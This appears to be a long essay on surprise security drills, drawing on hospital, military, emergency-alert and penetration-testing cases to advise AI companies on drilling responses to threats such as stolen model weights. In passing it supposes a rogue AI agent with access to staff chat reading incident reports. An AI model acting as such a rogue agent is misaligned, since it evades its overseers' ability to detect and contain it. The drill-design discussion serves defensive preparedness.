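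An AI company that wants to know its own pass rate would have to test itself many times. If it ran one short drill a month and passed 9 out of 12, its true pass rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about a half to nine in ten. This estimate is imprecise but far more useful than a single result, and the range of response times would be informative after many fewer drills.

Small drills also take much less work. According to New York City's *Mystery Patient Drill Overview and Checklist*, the hospital doesn't have to write a scenario, and the debrief takes ten minutes. RAND's exercise needs four assessors for up to four hours, two clinicians and a full command centre for 75 minutes, and three or four weeks of preparation.

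But no number of mask checks would have revealed that the emergency department and the command centre lost track of each other. That kind of failure appears only when both teams are working on the same emergency. A company would do best to run small drills often and occasionally a deep one aimed at the handovers between teams.

### How the drills protected real patients

RAND kept its exercise almost entirely separate from patient care. Nobody moved or treated patients for the exercise, and the emergency department had to release only two staff members. ASPR suggests telling two extra clinicians in advance so that they can take over the players' patients when the exercise starts. It also suggests scheduling a fake meeting for the same time so that the right managers are in the building, but concedes that this removes some of the surprise.

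These protections made the exercise less realistic. The assessors introduced themselves and announced the bombing, so the exercise did not test whether anyone would recognise an emergency. It also counted an emergency department bed as free as soon as somebody named a place upstairs for the patient. In reality a patient has to wait for treatment, a porter and a lift, and ASPR warns that the bed figures are likely to be higher than in a real event. Paper patients also put less pressure on staff. *Determining surgical surge capacity with a hybrid simulation exercise* describes a trauma centre that used 103 casualties in make-up, along with simulation cards, and found that the live casualties raised stress and revealed things that earlier tabletop exercises had missed.

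Because staff believed the actor was ill, mystery-patient drills tested recognition directly and needed firm stopping rules. New York City's *Mystery Patient Drill Exercise Plan (Template)* (2016) requires the actor to refuse medication and invasive procedures, and lets the actor end the drill if staff start to move other patients or call the media. Employees who know about the drill can also stop it at any point. In the 2015–16 series, each drill ended once a clinician had made an initial evaluation, or after 30 minutes if nobody had assessed the actor.

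Because the drills stopped so early, they tested only the first few minutes of an outbreak. They didn't test whether the hospital could trace the people who had sat near the patient, or whether its call to the health department would have reached the right person. The actors could not fake a fever, so they said they had taken medicine for it. Afterwards, evaluators asked the staff whether they had known or suspected it was a drill. Any company that runs surprise drills should ask the same question, because a fast response means much less if half the team had guessed.

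### Features a company could copy

Outside assessors would be the hardest feature for AI companies to copy. A nurse from another hospital understands an emergency department at once, but few outsiders know an AI company's internal systems, and competitors are unlikely to let each other's engineers watch a security emergency. Staff from an auditor, a cloud provider or a nonprofit evaluator could do the job under a confidentiality agreement if the company gave them short scripts and a clock rather than a manual to study. ASPR tells hospitals that can't find outsiders to use their own staff and instruct them not to fill gaps in the data from what they already know. A company could do the same for routine drills, but it would still need outsiders for any result it wanted the public to believe.

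An AI company could more easily copy the drill's small scale. One on-call engineer could respond to the drill while a colleague who knows it is a drill covers the real alerts, just as the extra clinicians covered the real patients.

The short drills should include people outside the technical teams. In the 2026 series, a security guard, receptionist or registration clerk met the actor first in 70% of drills. At an AI company, a customer support worker may well be the first to hear of a serious fault. A control team could send a support worker a worrying report, see whether it reaches the security team within ten minutes, and try again a month later with a different worker and a different fault. The fault should vary because staff may otherwise learn to recognise only the drill.

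Feedback can follow a drill almost immediately. RAND's spreadsheets produced graphs of the response as soon as the 75 minutes ended, in time for the debrief. New York's hospitals held a short debrief on the spot, and the city recommended a draft after-action report within ten working days and a final improvement plan within 30 days of the drill. After a 3 a.m. drill, a company could hold a ten-minute call before the engineer goes back to bed and leave the longer discussion until the afternoon.

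## Armed forces: surprise inspections and the 1997 Eligible Receiver exercise

In the late 1940s, a US Air Force bomber commander could lose his job if his base failed a surprise inspection, whereas RAND kept no records of individual performance in its hospital tests. In the 1997 Eligible Receiver exercise, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, attacked the US military's own computer networks without telling most of the people who ran them.

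### The practice attack on Dayton

Strategic Air Command controlled the long-range bombers that would have carried American atomic bombs in a war. After the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in June 1948, the command's chief briefed the heads of the armed services on its readiness and seemed poorly informed. The Air Force sent the aviator Charles Lindbergh to inspect the command, and he reported that its people lacked experience in their main task. General Curtis LeMay then took over the command.

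In January 1949 LeMay ordered every available bomber to make a simulated attack on Dayton, Ohio, at night and from high altitude, using radar to find the target. He later claimed that not one aircraft completed the mission as briefed. The command's official history is less damning, according to retired Air Force colonel Meilinger's article *How LeMay Transformed Strategic Air Command* (2014). One bomb group had scheduled 15 B-36 bombers. Six aborted the mission and three more couldn't make a simulated drop because their radar malfunctioned, so at most six made one. Other groups did about as badly, and the average miss was two miles.

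LeMay had announced the raid, and the crews knew the target but still couldn't reach or hit it. When an announced exercise goes this badly, a surprise one would add little, and the money is better spent on training. LeMay opened a school for selected crews in June 1949. Each bomber wing (the main unit at a base) sent three crews to each class, and they went home to teach the others. After eight classes, bombing scores at the school had improved by more than 50 percent.

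### Inspections without warning

The Air Force inspector Wiitala, in *The Inspector General*, credits LeMay with creating the operational readiness inspection in response to the Dayton result. Meilinger traces it to readiness tests that began in early 1948, before LeMay arrived, and says LeMay made them more demanding. An inspection team flew into a base unannounced and told the wing commander to assume that war had broken out and carry out the war plan. The inspectors checked how many aircraft were fit to fly, how well the crews flew and bombed by radar, and whether the wing could keep up a maximum effort for several days.

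In *Oh the times are they really a changin*, Dufraine describes a surprise inspection of Malmstrom Air Force Base, a nuclear missile base in Montana. The inspectors radioed the control tower when they were 15 nautical miles away, then spent the next week examining the base. Dufraine, then a lieutenant, belonged to the last missile crew they tested in a simulator. His squadron, group and wing commanders all waited at the simulator door to cheer the crew on.

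A commander whose wing failed could lose his job, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SAC's Half Century*. After dismissing someone over an accident, LeMay explained that he couldn't "tell the difference between unlucky and unskilled". From December 1949, the best crews could win promotion on the spot, but if one member failed a test flight, the whole crew lost its new ranks.

Failure didn't always end a career or stop a unit's work. In a later inspection at Malmstrom, after Strategic Air Command had closed, about 90 officials found deficiencies that required a repeat test in 90 days. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the problems were limited and did not justify suspending the missile wing's mission.

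LeMay expected crews to learn the test instead of the task. He had the targets, aiming points, altitudes and directions of approach changed frequently so that crews couldn't raise their scores by flying a familiar route. He also banned the reflectors that made targets easier to find on radar. Specialist teams on the ground measured where each simulated bomb would have landed, so crews did not score themselves. The number of these radar-scored runs rose from 888 in 1946 to 43,722 in 1950.

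From late 1956, the command also kept some bombers on continuous alert. Its alert drills were no-notice in the strict sense, because crews ran to their aircraft when the klaxon sounded without knowing whether war had begun. Sometimes a recall reached them as they started the engines. At other times they took off, refuelled in the air and headed for their targets before learning that it was an exercise.

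By the mid-1950s Strategic Air Command had a reputation for precision, which Meilinger partly credits to the inspections. But LeMay also brought in new aircraft, more training, better housing and faster promotion, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from surprise. Meilinger adds that some staff grew weary and resentful of the constant demand for perfection.

### Who knew about Eligible Receiver

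Eligible Receiver is a series of no-notice exercises directed by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American military officer. The NSA's director, General Kenneth Minihan, wanted the 1997 exercise to include a real attack on military networks. His previous command had often detected intruders in those networks, but few senior officers were interested. Kaplan (2016), in *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military*, reports that Minihan needed a year to get permission. The secretary of defense had to consent in writing. The NSA's lawyer, Richard Marshall, approved every step the attackers took and briefed the Pentagon's chief lawyer and the attorney general.

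Kaplan writes that only the people carrying out and monitoring the attack could know about it, and that within the NSA this meant the attackers, Marshall and the most senior officials. But *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive at George Washington University, lists an order for a crisis team to provide 24-hour coverage of the exercise, and staffing memos to the armed services and federal agencies. Besides the network attack, the team worked on invented events, including a hijacked ship and hostages at satellite tracking stations. Its members evidently knew that they were in an exercise, but the officers and technicians whose computers the NSA attacked did not.

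The military later had formal rules for this sort of partial secrecy. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Notice Interoperability Exercise Program* (2008), a small group starts planning about 15 months ahead and shares information only with those who need it. The chairman normally sends a message to senior members of the participating organisations two or three days before the start, so "no-notice" can mean that only the people below them get no warning. The 1997 rules may have been different.

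Because the exercise was secret, NSA security staff began to investigate Marshall for espionage when they noticed that he was arriving at strange hours and using an encrypted phone more than usual. A senior official told one security officer the truth and ordered that officer to keep pretending to investigate until the exercise was over. Marshall confirmed in Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* that NSA security had "interviewed" him as a possible spy. The security staff's suspicion of Marshall was probably the best detection in the exercise, and nobody had planned to test it. The control team at an AI company would leave similar traces, such as late meetings and unusual access to systems. If the security team notices them, the company should count this as a success, even if it spoils the drill.

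### The attackers' rules

The attackers could use only equipment and software that anyone could buy or download, not the NSA's secret tools. This made the result more worrying, because a much poorer adversary could have done the same. The team had two weeks, with a possible extension of two more. Kaplan puts its size at 25 people, while Levi, the host of a podcast on computer security, puts it at about 40, including part-timers and people in the field.

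Levi describes the other rules most fully. The attackers could target only departments whose sites displayed a login banner, and they had to avoid permanent harm. The organisers could halt the exercise, and if the attack went too well, they could restart it or restrict the attackers further. Two of the three field squads were made easy to catch, to give the defenders some practice.

The scenario began with attacks on electricity and emergency phone lines in eight American cities and on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. The organisers ran this phase, the most dangerous, only as a tabletop exercise based on known weaknesses. Even on the military networks, the attackers sometimes left a text file to record that they would have disabled the system at that point. These files are evidence that the attackers got in, but not of how the staff would have coped without the system.

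According to Kaplan, they went further in other places, altering messages, deleting files and erasing hard drives. The harm may have been temporary, but systems were still being restored about three weeks after the exercise, according to the Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a heavily redacted set of slides from that time.

### What the defenders noticed

The exercise started on Monday, June 9, 1997. On the first day the attackers got into the National Military Command Center, which would pass on the president's orders in a war, and most of the officers running its computers didn't notice. Within four days the attackers had met their goals, and the general in charge ended the exercise. They had gained full control of systems on more than 35 government networks, according to Security Magazine. Keith Abernethy, who chose the targets, said his team had used only about 30 percent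 of what it could have done.

Levi counts just two cases in which anyone on the networks detected the attack. In one, an officer emailed his commander, "I don't trust my command-control." In the other, a Marine in the Pacific noticed something odd on his computer system. Kaplan writes that the Marine disconnected a server, while Levi writes that he blocked all but essential traffic from people he trusted. Both say that he acted on his own initiative and that it worked.

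The Marine acted even though no plan called for it. A more cautious colleague might have waited for permission, and in June 1997 it was unclear who could have given it. An AI company can't count on having someone like the Marine on duty, but it can give every on-call engineer written authority to disconnect a suspicious system, then run a drill to find out whether the engineers believe they have that authority.

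### How reports travelled

The officer's email went to the attackers, who were intercepting messages on the network he had just said he distrusted. According to Levi, the US Navy detected the squad on the "hijacked" ship and commanders ordered a raid. The attackers sent a false order cancelling it, and the raid went ahead only after the attackers revealed who they were. Intruders may be able to read reports sent over the affected network, so an AI company that suspects a theft or a rogue agent with access to staff chat needs another way to communicate. A drill should check that the night shift knows what it is.

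When reports did arrive, it was often unclear who should handle them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a declassified briefing, concluded that the Defense Department had no structure for coordinating its defence and little ability to detect or assess an attack. National decision-making was too slow to keep up with the attacks. Byron, a Marine general on the military's policy staff, added in a set of memos titled *Observation Report* that it was hard to tell a series of crimes from an attack on the country. That distinction would determine whether the police or the military should respond.

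Byron also complained that the planned events gave the policy staff nothing to do, and that other participants dismissed them as irrelevant when they tried to explain what a strategic attack by another country would mean. Only four policy officers took much part. The exercise revealed a serious problem with top-level decisions, but it left out some of the people who would have had to help make them.

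A few weeks later, Air Force General John Campbell presented the results to senior officials. John Hamre, the new deputy secretary of defense, asked who was in charge of fixing the problem, and according to Kaplan, nobody in the room knew.

### What changed afterwards

The technical repairs started within two weeks. Organisational change took much longer:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9–13, 1997 | The exercise takes place |
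| June 23 – July 3, 1997 | Technical teams are due to brief and help the commands that the NSA attacked |
| February 1998 | Real intruders enter Defense Department systems |
| December 1998 | The department creates a joint task force to defend its networks |
| June 1999 | The task force becomes fully operational |

The February 1998 intrusions came less than eight months after the exercise. Officials feared a coordinated attack connected with American operations in the Gulf. After more than three weeks, the FBI served warrants on the attackers, two 16-year-old boys in California. The Joint Chiefs' briefing concluded that the case had confirmed the findings of Eligible Receiver, because the department still lacked an effective warning system and its organisation still prevented it from reacting well.

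The case shows that the weaknesses the NSA found were not products of an unrealistic scenario. It also shows that a drill achieves little by itself. Technical teams could visit a command and repair its computers in a few days, but putting someone in charge meant taking authority from existing organisations, which happened only after 18 months and a real intrusion.

The new task force reported directly to Hamre, and Campbell ran it. In Route Fifty's *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (1999), Campbell traced its origin to Eligible Receiver. The exercise also sped up plans for a scale of alert levels for computer networks, modelled on the one the military uses for war. After several reorganisations, the task force became part of today's U.S. Cyber Command. Marshall said 20 years later that the department had applied some of the lessons but postponed others for reasons of policy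 and money.

The public learned little about this for years. Michael Sare, the Navy captain who had led the attackers, eventually filed a freedom of information request for documents about the exercise. Some were still coming out in 2021, when the National Security Archive published the final observation report.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The attackers' early success ended Eligible Receiver. When the opposing side also succeeded early in Millennium Challenge 2002, the organisers started the game again. US Joint Forces Command ran this huge war game, which combined live troops with computer simulation, to try out new ideas about fighting wars. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing side, which represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. He struck first and sank much of the American fleet in the simulation.

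The organisers restored the ships and continued. They also limited what Van Riper's forces could do, including how they used their air defences. Van Riper gave up command of the opposing side partway through, and the American side went on to win.

The organisers had a reasonable defence. Real soldiers, ships and aircraft were available for a fixed period, and stopping after the first defeat would have wasted most of it. Restoring the sunk fleet let its crews try again. The organisers also regarded the event as an experiment with many parts, and saw no reason to abandon the others because of a disaster in one. Some restrictions also allowed live units to carry out landings they had come to practise.

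Van Riper accepted restoring the ships so that training could continue, but he objected that the organisers had promised a free contest and then scripted the result. In his view, they could no longer claim that the game had validated their ideas, and American troops might go to war relying on concepts that had never been tested against a real opponent.

Van Riper has the stronger argument. The practical reasons for a restart are strong, but they justify only further practice, and a win under new restrictions isn't evidence that the original plan works. The organisers should have kept the first result as the answer to whether the fleet could survive a surprise attack, and could have reported the later rounds separately. Similarly, if an AI company's control team lets a simulated thief "copy" the weights in 20 minutes, the team may well rewind the scenario so that staff can practise shutting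 accounts, but the after-action report should still record that the thief got away with the weights.

### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

In January 2014, the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom, where Dufraine had once faced the inspectors, had cheated on a monthly proficiency test. Some had shared answers by text message, and others had known and not reported it. Investigators found the messages while looking into suspected drug offences.

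The test allowed a few mistakes, but commanders used the scores when deciding promotions, and officers felt that anything below a perfect score would hurt their careers. Deborah Lee James, the secretary of the Air Force, concluded that the demand for perfection had created a climate of stress and fear. The Air Force removed several commanders at the base, and the head of the missile wing resigned.

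The officers may have known their jobs well and cheated only to turn a good score into a perfect one. But their superiors could no longer tell from the scores whether the officers knew their jobs, and had no reason to look more closely at a unit with excellent marks.

Making these scheduled written tests unannounced would not necessarily have prevented this, because people could still share the answers with colleagues who took the test later. If an AI company sends the same false alert to six on-call engineers over six weeks, the first may warn the other five. Changing the targets, as LeMay did, is a good remedy, though it makes the results harder to compare. Lowering the stakes for individuals would also help, because an engineer who has nothing to fear from a slow response has less reason to ask what is coming.

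### Tests that teach and tests that grade

The attackers were free to embarrass the commands they targeted because the NSA was not part of those commands. But Minihan had an interest in a spectacular success, since he wanted the military to take network attacks seriously and had been arguing for a larger budget. To counter this, the attackers brought records of the intrusion to the briefing in case anyone doubted them. They were less independent of their own superiors. Sare's draft included an embarrassing finding about the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Minihan had him delete it, explaining that there was "no need to piss off a four-star".

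Van Riper was about as independent an opponent as an organiser could hire, but Millennium Challenge still failed as a test because the people whose ideas were being tested also controlled the rules. An AI company could make a similar mistake by hiring outsiders to play the thief while letting the head of security decide when to restart the drill and what to leave out of the report. Someone who doesn't report to the head of security should make those decisions, and the outsiders should be able to add a dissent to the report.

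A teaching drill can stop halfway so that people can hear a mistake explained and try again, while a graded drill has to treat everyone alike and count the first attempt. LeMay largely separated the two, using a school to improve crews and inspectors to judge wings. A company with one small security team will be tempted to combine them, and staff will then treat every drill as a grade. It could announce in advance that most surprise drills are for learning and that managers will never see individual results, then reserve one or two a year for a formal assessment of the whole company. Even in those, the serious consequences should fall on executives who leave a known problem unfixed. Eligible Receiver showed in June 1997 that nobody was in charge, so when the same problem was found in February 1998, the department could fairly have blamed its leaders.

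## When a surprise drill causes harm

Eligible Receiver damaged military computers, which technicians could repair. On January 13, 2018, a no-notice drill in Hawaii ended with a false public warning of an incoming missile. Other surprise tests have brought armed police to a children's psychiatric hospital and put two security consultants in jail. The organisers mostly had sensible aims, but they skipped precautions that would have taken little effort.

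### The missile alert in Hawaii

Warning officers at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency used a 20-step checklist to practise for a missile attack. A colleague would phone the watch centre, pretending to call from US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would report a launch. The officers would finish by sending a test message to a FEMA computer system, and nothing would reach the public.

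The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and phone networks, investigated what went wrong. In *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, FCC lawyer Wiley (2018) reported that Hawaii's emergency management agency regularly ran the drill without notice to imitate real conditions. The midnight shift had already completed one drill that night without trouble. Its supervisor decided to run another at the 8 a.m. shift change because the incoming officers would find it hard to respond well then.

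This was a reasonable thing to test. But according to *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, the FCC's testimony to the Senate (McGinnis, 2018), the supervisor mentioned the drill to the day supervisor only minutes beforehand and put nothing in writing. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the departing shift and was not in the watch centre when it began.

The midnight supervisor phoned in and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but otherwise used the wording of a real alert, including "this is not a drill". Three warning officers heard it on a speakerphone. The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise".

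*False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), the report by Hawaii's own investigator, a retired general, reproduces the drill checklist. Staff only pretended to sound the sirens, call the counties and lock the doors, but they carried out step 3, activating the alert system, on the real software. Its menu listed test alerts and live alerts together. When the officer chose the live one, the confirmation prompt had the same wording as the prompt for a test, and he clicked "yes".

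| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | The midnight supervisor starts the drill |
| 8:07 | The officer sends the live alert |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds, and the watch centre realises that the alert is public |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert, which stops further transmission but retracts nothing |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on social media |
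| 8:24 | The governor shares it, having been unable to earlier because he did not know his Twitter password |
| 8:30 | The agency phones FEMA, and they quickly agree on the type of correction to send |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out to phones, televisions and radios |

The agency took one minute to detect the mistake and 37 to contain it. In that time Honolulu's police received more than 5,500 calls and could answer only about 3,000, according to Civil Beat's *False Missile Threat Mistakenly Triggered As Part Of Internal Drill* (2018). Some callers with unrelated emergencies may not have gotten through. The agency had no correction ready, and Oliveira found that it wrongly believed it had to consult FEMA before sending one. After FEMA agreed, the correction took another quarter of an hour.

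More drills of the same kind would probably not have exposed this gap, because the January 13 drill stopped after step 7 and the steps for standing down came at the end of the checklist. The agency's planners had already noticed the need for an "all clear" message. In December they ran three no-notice exercises with a written plan, an evaluation guide and a formal after-action report, but the report did not mention the problem. Meanwhile, the shifts were running their own drills without any of these controls.

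### Who or what was at fault in Hawaii

The state dismissed the officer. Oliveira found that colleagues had worried about his work for more than ten years and that he had confused drills with real events at least twice. The FCC's investigators could not interview him and at first could not rule out that he had known it was a drill and clicked the wrong option. The final report accepted that he had believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* (2018).

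A second approver would have helped in either case. McGinnis pointed out that nobody else on duty believed the message, so requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert. This finding is more useful than the officer's poor record, because every organisation will sometimes have a tired or confused person at the keyboard.

The agency's records showed 26 earlier successful runs of the checklist, which may have made the drill look safe. But if each run had a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the public, the agency would have had about a 1 in 4 chance of 26 clean runs in a row. It had also held six missile drills in the previous eight days, according to Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018). The FCC concluded that such frequent drills, without proper safeguards, had made a false alert more likely. It advised agencies to "carefully consider"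 how often to hold surprise drills and to supervise them properly, but did not tell agencies to give them up. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018) quotes this advice.

The first safeguard to take from Hawaii is to clearly mark any drill message that could reach people outside the organization. The two investigations differ on where "this is not a drill" came from. Wiley wrote that the supervisor had departed from the agency's script, whereas Oliveira wrote that he or she had recorded the text from the checklist manual. Both the FCC and Oliveira recommended banning the phrase from drills. An AI company that wants its engineer to take a 3 a.m. alert seriously can't label the alert as a drill. But it can keep the alert on a system that can't send messages to customers, and put "DRILL" on every draft notice or press statement that the control team supplies.

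The company also needs a correction ready before the drill starts. The FCC recommended sending corrections over the same systems as the false alert, since people who saw a warning on their phones may never look at the agency's Twitter account.

### An armed-intruder drill at a children's hospital

The Hawthorn Center was a state-run psychiatric hospital near Detroit with about 50 child patients. On December 21, 2022, a front-desk worker announced over the loudspeakers that there were intruders in the building. A second announcement said two men with AR-15 rifles had fired shots. Both announcements were false and were part of a drill. Michigan's health department held such drills regularly but usually told staff and local police beforehand, according to ASIS International's *Legal Report* (2024).

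This time, few people knew about the drill beforehand. Berg reports in *Michigan to pay $13M settlement after holding active shooter drill* that Derek Leppek, the hospital's safety coordinator, had told a committee the day before to expect a drill within days. Twelve people, including Leppek, attended that meeting, and the hospital has about 200 staff on a typical day. Leppek told state investigators that he had run the drill unannounced, just as he would a fire drill. That comparison is poor because people who hear a fire alarm just have to walk outside, and most of them suspect a drill. At Hawthorn, people heard an announcement that a gunman was nearby, and according to a lawsuit, the hospital's director had told the front-desk worker to sound genuinely afraid.

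Staff pushed furniture against doors, gave the children hairbrushes to use as weapons, and texted their families, believing they were about to die. Many called 911. Dispatchers sent 50 emergency vehicles, Berg reports, because nobody had told them about the drill. The two unarmed employees playing the intruders walked out of the building to find police pointing guns at them.

One of the two, Brandon Woodruff, said in his lawsuit that he had spent at least 30 minutes under police control, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Employee held at gunpoint during unannounced active shooter drill* (2023). Leppek had asked him to carry an object while he walked around, but Woodruff found the request odd and didn't do it.

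The state agreed to pay $13 million without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge approved the settlement in October 2024. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that each child would receive roughly $60,000 and that 90 staff would receive an average of more than $50,000, depending on their scores on a trauma exam. Lawsuits alleged that some children had harmed themselves or become more aggressive after the drill, according to Michigan Public's *Parents and employees sue after surprise active-shooter drill* (2023). One employee whose great-nephew was injured in a school shooting had a panic attack.

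Hawthorn needed at least four safeguards. The most obvious was for the organisers to warn outside responders themselves. A charity in Omaha hired a man to stage a shooting in 2022 and relied on his assurance that police would be present, according to Police1, but nobody had warned the police. ABC News' *Nebraska man accepts plea deal in case of an active shooter drill* reported that the man later pleaded no contest to four counts of making a terroristic threat. An AI company whose drill might prompt a call to the police or its cloud provider should warn both directly and give them a number that someone will answer throughout the drill.

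The second was a stop phrase. The role-players told the police that it was a drill, but a real gunman might say the same. Leppek ended up in a police car, trying to convince officers that it was only a drill. A stop phrase works only if the people who hear it already know it and can check it with someone they trust. Anyone in the drill should be able to use it, including a junior employee who is frightened or has noticed something dangerous.

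The third was a rule that a real emergency ends the drill. Hawthorn had a real emergency once armed officers were on their way, even though the gunmen were imaginary. The control team should have called off the drill over the loudspeakers and phoned the dispatchers as soon as it learned of the first 911 call. At an AI company, the same rule would apply if a real intrusion began during a drill, or if a simulated one led an engineer to shut down a service that customers needed.

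The last was to exclude people likely to be harmed. No lesson about locking doors could justify frightening children in psychiatric care. A company's on-call engineers are much less vulnerable, but a drill should still exclude anyone who has just lost a relative or spent the week on a real security breach.

### Permission from the wrong people

In August 2018, the Michigan Democratic Party set out to test whether its campaign staff would give their passwords to a fake website. Its contractor copied the login page of VoteBuilder, a voter database Democrats use nationwide. The security firm Lookout found the copy as soon as it went live, before the party had tested anyone, according to Gizmodo's *DNC Now Says 'Hacking Attempt' Was Just a Phishing Test*.

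The Democratic National Committee (DNC), which controls access to VoteBuilder, didn't know about the test, and nothing on the page identified it as training. The committee's response plan required it to report hacking attempts to law enforcement, so it notified the FBI, according to The New York Times' *Attempted Hacking of Voter Database Was a False Alarm, Democratic Party Says* (2018). It also told the public, and WHYY's *DNC says it thwarted hacking attempt on its voter database* quotes the committee's security chief, Bob Lord, calling the attempt "further proof" of constant threats. Late that evening, Lord acknowledged that it had been a test.

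Lord told the Associated Press that the episode showed how much better connected the committee had become to security companies (Barrow, 2018, *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test*). He had a point, since outsiders had spotted the page, its host had suspended the account, and the committee had followed its plan. This was arguably a better test of the national committee than the one Michigan had meant to give its own staff. But it took up the FBI's time, and the party had to retract a public accusation.

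If Michigan had told Lord and nobody else, he could have let his team respond normally but stopped the call to the FBI. A drill needs a control-team member like this at every point where it could affect people outside the organization. In Hawaii, that point was the alert terminal. At an AI company, these points would include the people who contact the police, customers, journalists and cloud providers.

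The security testers Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn had written permission when they set off an alarm at the Dallas County Courthouse in Iowa on September 11, 2019. Iowa's state courts had hired their employer, Coalfire, to test security. Their lawyer, Diaz (2026), says in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that six law enforcement officials told the two men they were free to go. Then the sheriff arrived. According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026), he insisted that only he could authorise such work and had them charged with burglary. KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) reported that they went to jail, with bail set at $100,000, and that prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2020.

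The state courts used the building, but the county owned and protected it. Court employees also said they had wanted a test of electronic access to records, not a break-in (The Washington Times, 2019). The testers say the courts authorised physical tests at five locations (De Mercurio and Wynn, 2026, *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*). An outside law firm found misunderstandings over the contract. In January 2026 the county agreed to pay the two men $600,000, which ended the lawsuit but did not establish exactly what the contract had allowed.

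The two testers had also entered two other court buildings unnoticed, but they were jailed over the one where the alarm worked. Written authority would have protected them better if it had named each building, stated what they could do there and been signed by whoever controlled that building. An AI company's head of security can authorise a drill on the company's own systems, but a drill that involves rented servers also needs the cloud provider's signature.

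### The dispute over deceiving employees

In April 2013, two masked men fired blanks at teachers during a drill at a school in Halfway, Oregon, while no students were there. School officials said they wanted to see how many staff would survive an attack, according to Education Week's *Teacher Files Lawsuit Over Active-Shooter Drill* (2015). The ABA Journal reported that some teachers said they had learned from the drill, and that one began keeping her classroom door locked. Another teacher, Linda McLean, sued, saying the drill had left her with lasting trauma and unable to return to work.

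An announced drill could have taught the same lesson about doors. Even Tzviel Blankchtein, a security trainer who told Security Management that advance notice keeps a drill from testing how people would really respond, won't hold no-notice drills in hospitals. Lee Clarke, a sociologist, gave the magazine the example of a surgeon who makes a mistake because of the excitement over a supposed gunman. A drill meant to test the staff would then harm a patient.

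But the public also suffers if nobody tests the people it depends on. The deception in New York's mystery-patient drills seems easy to defend, because nurses expect to meet sick people at work and the drills ended before treatment began. Making employees believe they are about to die is much harder to defend.

A false alert about stolen model weights is closer to the nurses' case, since on-call engineers expect alarms. It could still do harm if it made a real colleague look like the thief or led the engineer to fear dismissal, so a company should make sure neither happens.

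The usual compromise is to get people's general consent to drills without telling them the dates. Leppek's warning to the committee was a version of this, and it failed because it reached so few people. Consent also means little if people don't know what they are agreeing to. Teachers in Indiana volunteered for a January 2019 training session on shootings without knowing what it involved, and the trainers shot them at close range, leaving welts and bruises (Education Week, 2020).

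An AI company should therefore describe the kinds of emergency it may simulate and what it will never do, such as threaten anyone's safety. Staff should be able to opt out without giving their manager a reason. Woodruff, who was expecting his first child, feared losing his job if he refused to play an intruder. A lawyer told ClickOnDetroit (*State pays $13M settlement for unannounced active shooter drill*, 2024) that the front-desk worker at Hawthorn had asked whether the announcement was a good idea, but her superiors ordered her to make it.

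### What the safeguards give up

Most of these protections make a drill less realistic:

| Safeguard | What the drill can no longer test |
|---|---|
| Marking on outgoing messages | How outsiders would react to the real message |
| Stop phrase | Whether people would carry on if they had no way out |
| Control-team member at each exit point | Whether a call or notice would have reached the right person outside |
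| Written authority | Very little, if the people who sign keep the secret |
| Warning to outside responders | How police or a cloud provider would respond to a surprise |
| A real emergency ends the drill | How staff would handle two emergencies at once |
| Exclusion of people likely to be harmed | How that night's normal team would have performed |
| General consent | How people respond when a drill has not crossed their minds |

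A company can recover some of this, for example by testing its contacts at the cloud provider in a separate, announced exercise. The effect of general consent is harder to undo, because it also changes how people respond to real emergencies. If a company simulates a theft of its weights three times a year and suffers a real one once in ten years, 30 of the 31 alarms in that decade will be drills. An engineer who assumes any given alarm is a drill will nearly always be right.

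The company can make it less important for engineers to guess correctly whether an emergency is a drill. An engineer could suspend a suspicious account first and consider whether it was a drill afterwards, as Strategic Air Command's bomber crews did when they answered the klaxon, as long as the suspension is easy to reverse. The officer in Hawaii also acted as if the emergency were real, but he could not take back the alert he sent. A second person should have to approve any irreversible action or contact with anyone outside the company before an engineer proceeds, in both drills and real emergencies.

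## Scoring a drill, and whether drills improve readiness

US nuclear power plants report a drill score every quarter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects them. The NRC uses the score to help decide how closely to supervise each plant. The scoring rules deal with problems an AI company would also face, such as when to start timing and whether one mistake can count as several failures.

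The NRC wrote the rules with the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. According to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*, a new edition replaced NEI (2013) at the end of 2024. The pass marks did not change.

### Three tasks with 15-minute limits

The score covers how well staff classify the emergency by official level, notify state and local authorities and, in the most serious cases, recommend ways to protect the public, such as evacuating an area. Each time staff must do one of these counts as an "opportunity", and they succeed only if they are both accurate and on time. A "general emergency", the highest level, normally creates four opportunities, because staff must classify it, report it, develop a recommendation and report that too.

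Staff have 15 minutes to classify an emergency once the plant's readings reach a preset threshold, and 15 minutes to make a recommendation once they have the data. They must start each notification within 15 minutes of the decision it reports. NEI warns against treating the classification limit as a grace period to repair the fault and avoid declaring an emergency.

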